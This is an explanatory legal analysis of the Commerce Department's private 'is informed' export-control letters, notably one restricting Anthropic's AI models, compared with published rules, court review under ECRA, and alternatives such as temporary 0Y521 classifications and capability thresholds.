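The Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, probably doesn't apply to most letters either. It excludes rules of "particular applicability", which GAO defines as rules that are addressed to an identified entity and concern what that entity may do, given its own circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) says the law's sponsors gave export licenses as an example. The letter to Anthropic seems to fit the exclusion, because it named one company and was based on a finding about that company's models.

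A letter can count as a rule even if it names its recipients. In 2019 GAO decided that a Federal Reserve letter to eight named bank holding companies was a rule that the Fed should have submitted to Congress, because it set out general expectations and did not address each bank's circumstances. The 2025 letters on chip-design software resemble that case in that BIS imposed similar requirements on three companies that dominate their industry.

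If GAO finds that an agency should have submitted a rule, Congress treats the rule as submitted once GAO's decision is printed in the *Congressional Record*. Congress can then use special procedures to pass a resolution overturning the rule, as it did in 2018 with a document about car loans. But the President can veto the resolution, so these procedures are a weak check on a letter his administration has just sent.

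### Kessler's testimony on other departments

Kessler testified in July 2026 that BIS does not need formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to send an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global, though it can still consult them.

ECRA mentions consultation. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described the Commerce Secretary as using the law's powers "in consultation with other agency heads". Kessler could reply that consulting them about the general process for sending letters is enough.

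| | Private letter | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The recipient | Everyone whose transactions the rule covers |
| Scope | Named products, customers or destinations, within the risk described in the clause BIS cites | Items that fit a published definition, or stated end uses and end users |
| Speed | Immediate, on receipt | Can be immediate on publication, but drafting and review may take months |
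| Reasons given | Often only a short finding of risk | Usually an explanation published with the rule |
| Visibility | Private unless someone discloses it | Public, in the *Federal Register* |
| Interagency role | No formal sign-off needed, according to Kessler | Varies, but other departments can usually comment on significant rules |
| Court review | No ordinary APA review, only narrow claims that BIS plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution | The same |
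| How it ends | BIS withdraws or changes it in another letter, or replaces it with a rule | BIS publishes another rule, an expiry date passes, or Congress overturns it |

### What courts can still review

ECRA rules out ordinary APA review of both letters and published rules. A company can still sue on the ground that the agency acted beyond its powers (an *ultra vires* claim), but such claims rarely succeed.

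BIS accused the delivery company FedEx of 53 violations involving aircraft parts for customers in France and Pakistan. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers by holding it liable for helping with violations it didn't know about. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit agreed that ECRA does not bar all court review. But FedEx had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary legal or factual error would not be enough. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and ruled against FedEx.

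Eleven days later the same court ruled against Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labor. The company argued that ECRA's provision for such a list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The D.C. Circuit answered that another provision, section 4813(a)(16), lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out the law, as long as it isn't otherwise prohibited. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security.

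These rulings would weaken several of the arguments against the Anthropic letter:

- Critics say that Lutnick went beyond the countries listed in section 744.22 of the EAR. But that section is a regulation, and the court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all.
- Critics point to the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS could not control remote use. Changji Esquel made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court rejected it.
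- Lutnick seems to have skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies in section 4817. This argument at least relies on the statute, but a court might not read those conditions as a clear prohibition. The government could also fall back on section 744.22(b).

The argument that Fable 5 is "informational material" comes closer to meeting the court's test, because section 4817 expressly forbids the Secretary to use the section's emerging-technology power on such material. However, a model is not much like a book. A court could therefore think that Lutnick had misread the law and still let the letter stand.

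The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but it may change little for the letters. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) describes the loss of agency power as a particular concern for agencies that, like BIS, rely on broad terms such as "national security". However, the decision rested on the APA's provisions on court review, which do not apply to BIS's work under ECRA. *Ultra vires* review was also more favorable to agencies than the old practice of deference.

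A company can also make constitutional claims. FedEx argued that BIS had violated its right to due process, and a lower court considered the argument before rejecting it. Anthropic could have argued that the government owed it some kind of hearing before or soon after the letter. A company that defies a letter can contest any civil penalty at a formal hearing, but it would have to risk the penalty first.

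The legal test is the same for letters and rules, but letters are harder to challenge in practice. Only the recipient is certain to know about a letter, and it may need BIS's goodwill to get licenses. BIS can also withdraw a letter before a judge decides the case, as it did a week after Legion LegalTech sued. To withdraw a rule, it has to publish another one.

### A British bank and two American models

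A US developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold in ECCN 4E091. No open model is as capable. A British bank with no foreign parent company wants either a copy of the weights or access over the internet. A rival US developer has an equally capable closed model, trained with as much computation.

The table compares what each developer would need under 4E091 as BIS wrote it and under a letter like Anthropic's, addressed only to the first developer. The last column assumes that 4E091 is no longer in force.

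| What the bank wants | Under 4E091 | Under a letter to the first developer |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer's weights | No license, because an exception covers British companies | License needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Online use of the first developer's model | No license | License needed, if online use is an export |
| The rival's weights | No license, under the same exception | No license |
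| Online use of the rival's model | No license | No license |

4E091 applies equally to both developers, but the letter applies only to the developer that receives it, so the bank can become the rival's customer. A Russian intelligence officer posing as a British customer can do the same, which makes the letter a poor defense against the risk it describes unless BIS also writes to the rival. The bank would have no reliable way to find out whether BIS had done so.

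But 4E091 would not have stopped the officer either, because neither developer would have needed a license under it to let him use its model online. BIS designed the rule to keep weights from spreading, whereas officials in June 2026 were worried about what users could get from a model's output. The letter at least addressed that danger by restricting one of the two models.

Small changes in the facts can also lead to different results. If the bank had an Indian parent company, 4E091 would require each developer to get a license to send it weights, and BIS would probably refuse. If the rival had reached the same capability with only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 4E091 would not cover its model. If the first developer replaced its model with one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 4E091 would cover the new model automatically, but a letter that named only the old model would not, so BIS would have to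 send another.

### Speed and secrecy against predictability

The best reason to use a letter is that some exports cannot be undone. A rule that takes effect a month after a company sends model weights abroad can't bring them back. Advance warning can also make things worse, because exporters may rush to ship before the rule takes effect. BIS's October 2023 notice to Nvidia ended one such waiting period early.

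Publishing a rule can be quick, however. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS put its rule on remote computing on public display on 16 November 2026 and that the rule took effect three days later. Most of the delay comes from drafting a rule and getting other officials to agree to it. Some of that time is useful. For example, a reviewer at another department might have asked why a letter about Russian and Chinese military intelligence applied to Anthropic's Canadian engineers.

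Secrecy can protect intelligence sources. If BIS learns that a distributor is a front for the GRU, publishing the reason for restricting exports to it might reveal how BIS found out. The distributor will notice when its orders stop arriving, but it may not learn why. Secrecy achieved much less in Anthropic's case, because the company had to tell its users that night why Fable 5 was no longer available.

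The Cato Institute argues that people should know the rules that govern them and be able to adjust their behavior in advance. It points out that the public learned of the restrictions from Anthropic, not from the government, and that almost nobody had expected export controls on a model already in use. A developer that cannot predict a letter may delay a safe product or spend money on the wrong safeguards. Its customers are worse off because they don't take part in the talks with the government. Spencer Fane advises customers to require AI suppliers to state in their contracts whether they have received an "is informed" letter and to promise to report any new one.

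A drawback of predictable rules is that companies can design around them. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to stay within published limits, and an AI developer could do the same by training a model just below a threshold. A letter leaves less room for this, because BIS can send another one as soon as it sees the new product. But designing around a limit isn't always evasion, since a product that stays below a well-set limit should be less dangerous.

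### Precision against singling out one firm

A letter can be much narrower than a rule. The 2021 letter to Cadence restricted sales to one customer without burdening other software companies. But when the risk comes from a type of product that several companies sell, a letter to only one of them can be unfair. The recipient loses sales to its competitors, and foreign buyers can still get the product.

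The Cato Institute argues that if advanced hacking abilities justified the letter to Anthropic, the government should also have restricted other models that had them. Just Security noted speculation that officials had targeted Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A private letter makes such suspicions hard to disprove, even if they are wrong, because outsiders can't compare the recipient with companies that BIS left alone.

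If officials were right that no other model on the market had exceeded Mythos's level, a published rule would have restricted only Anthropic at first, and later any other developer that reached the same level. BIS would have kept most of the letter's precision without naming a company, but officials would first have had to define that level.

### Room to negotiate against bargaining without standards

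BIS can quickly change a letter that turns out to be too broad. Nvidia got exemptions for its own development work within a week in 2022, and Anthropic had both models back after 18 days, with looser restrictions or none. By comparison, the government took 18 months to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. A private negotiation also lets a company discuss security flaws that it would not want to describe in a public comment.

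Without a standard, however, the government can ask for things unrelated to the original danger, such as Anthropic's help with rules for later models. Spencer Fane complains that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed and that they set no standard for the industry. The next company to receive a letter will not know what it must offer, and a small company may have nothing the government wants.

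This kind of bargaining can also happen with published rules. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, for example, after a deal with China. But companies could read the terms of that suspension and see when it would end, while Anthropic had to plan around a letter with no end date.

### The temporary 0Y521 classification

The temporary 0Y521 control that Mayer Brown suggests would be a middle course. BIS would publish the technical features that worry it, so every developer could see the threshold. The Y stands for one of five letters, and an AI model might go under 0D521, for software, or 0E521, for technology.

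Under BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), which created the category, Commerce can add an item only if the Departments of Defense and State agree that it offers a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. BIS consults its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, but it adds the item by a final rule without proposing it first, because it thinks advance notice would harm national security.

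A 0Y521 control requires a license for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The control expires after one year unless it is renewed or the item gets a permanent classification. BIS can renew it twice, but only if the United States has proposed a similar control to the relevant international group. The head of BIS can extend it further on national security or foreign policy grounds, and must publish that decision.

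The best precedent for AI is the software that BIS added in January 2020. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* defines it as software that lets a user pick out objects such as vehicles or houses in images taken from above, adjust those examples for scale, color and rotation, train a neural network on them, and use the network to find more. Any developer could compare its product with that definition. BIS (2022) extended the control for another year. In June 2026, the supplement still listed an end date of January 2023 for the software and one in 2016 for its only other item, an epoxy that hides components from X-rays.

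A 0Y521 control on Fable 5 would have been public, temporary and open to objections from the Pentagon and the State Department. It would not have affected Legion's developers in Canada. BIS can also write exceptions for a particular item, so it could have let Anthropic's trusted partners keep using Mythos 5 from the start.

The 0Y521 option has drawbacks. BIS does not allow appeals against the classification through its internal process. BIS may also describe an item by model number, so it could still single out one company's product, though it would have to do so publicly. And a 0Y521 control applies only to exports, so BIS would still have to show that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

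### A capability threshold, a public notice or a temporary letter

A published threshold could be based on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. For example, BIS could require a license for any closed model that can find a new flaw in a widely used browser and build a complete attack without human help. That would be closer to what worried officials than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a developer would not know whether the threshold applied until it had trained and tested the model. BIS would also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5.

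Spencer Fane expects the classified benchmarks under the June executive order to determine how often the government intervenes. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But if the threshold is also secret, developers will be no better at predicting a letter than Anthropic was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also use section 744.22(b) by publishing a notice in the *Federal Register* instead of sending an individual letter. The notice could cover every developer with a similar model, and BIS would not need to create a new classification. But BIS would have the same trouble justifying a worldwide requirement.

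BIS could also keep private letters for emergencies but make them temporary. Just Security says the letters often precede public restrictions, and in 2022 BIS published its chip rule seven weeks after its letter to Nvidia. BIS could set a similar deadline in each letter and let the requirement lapse if it hasn't published a rule by then. In the meantime, as Just Security suggests, Commerce could issue public guidance on the threat, what a company must do to resolve it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness.
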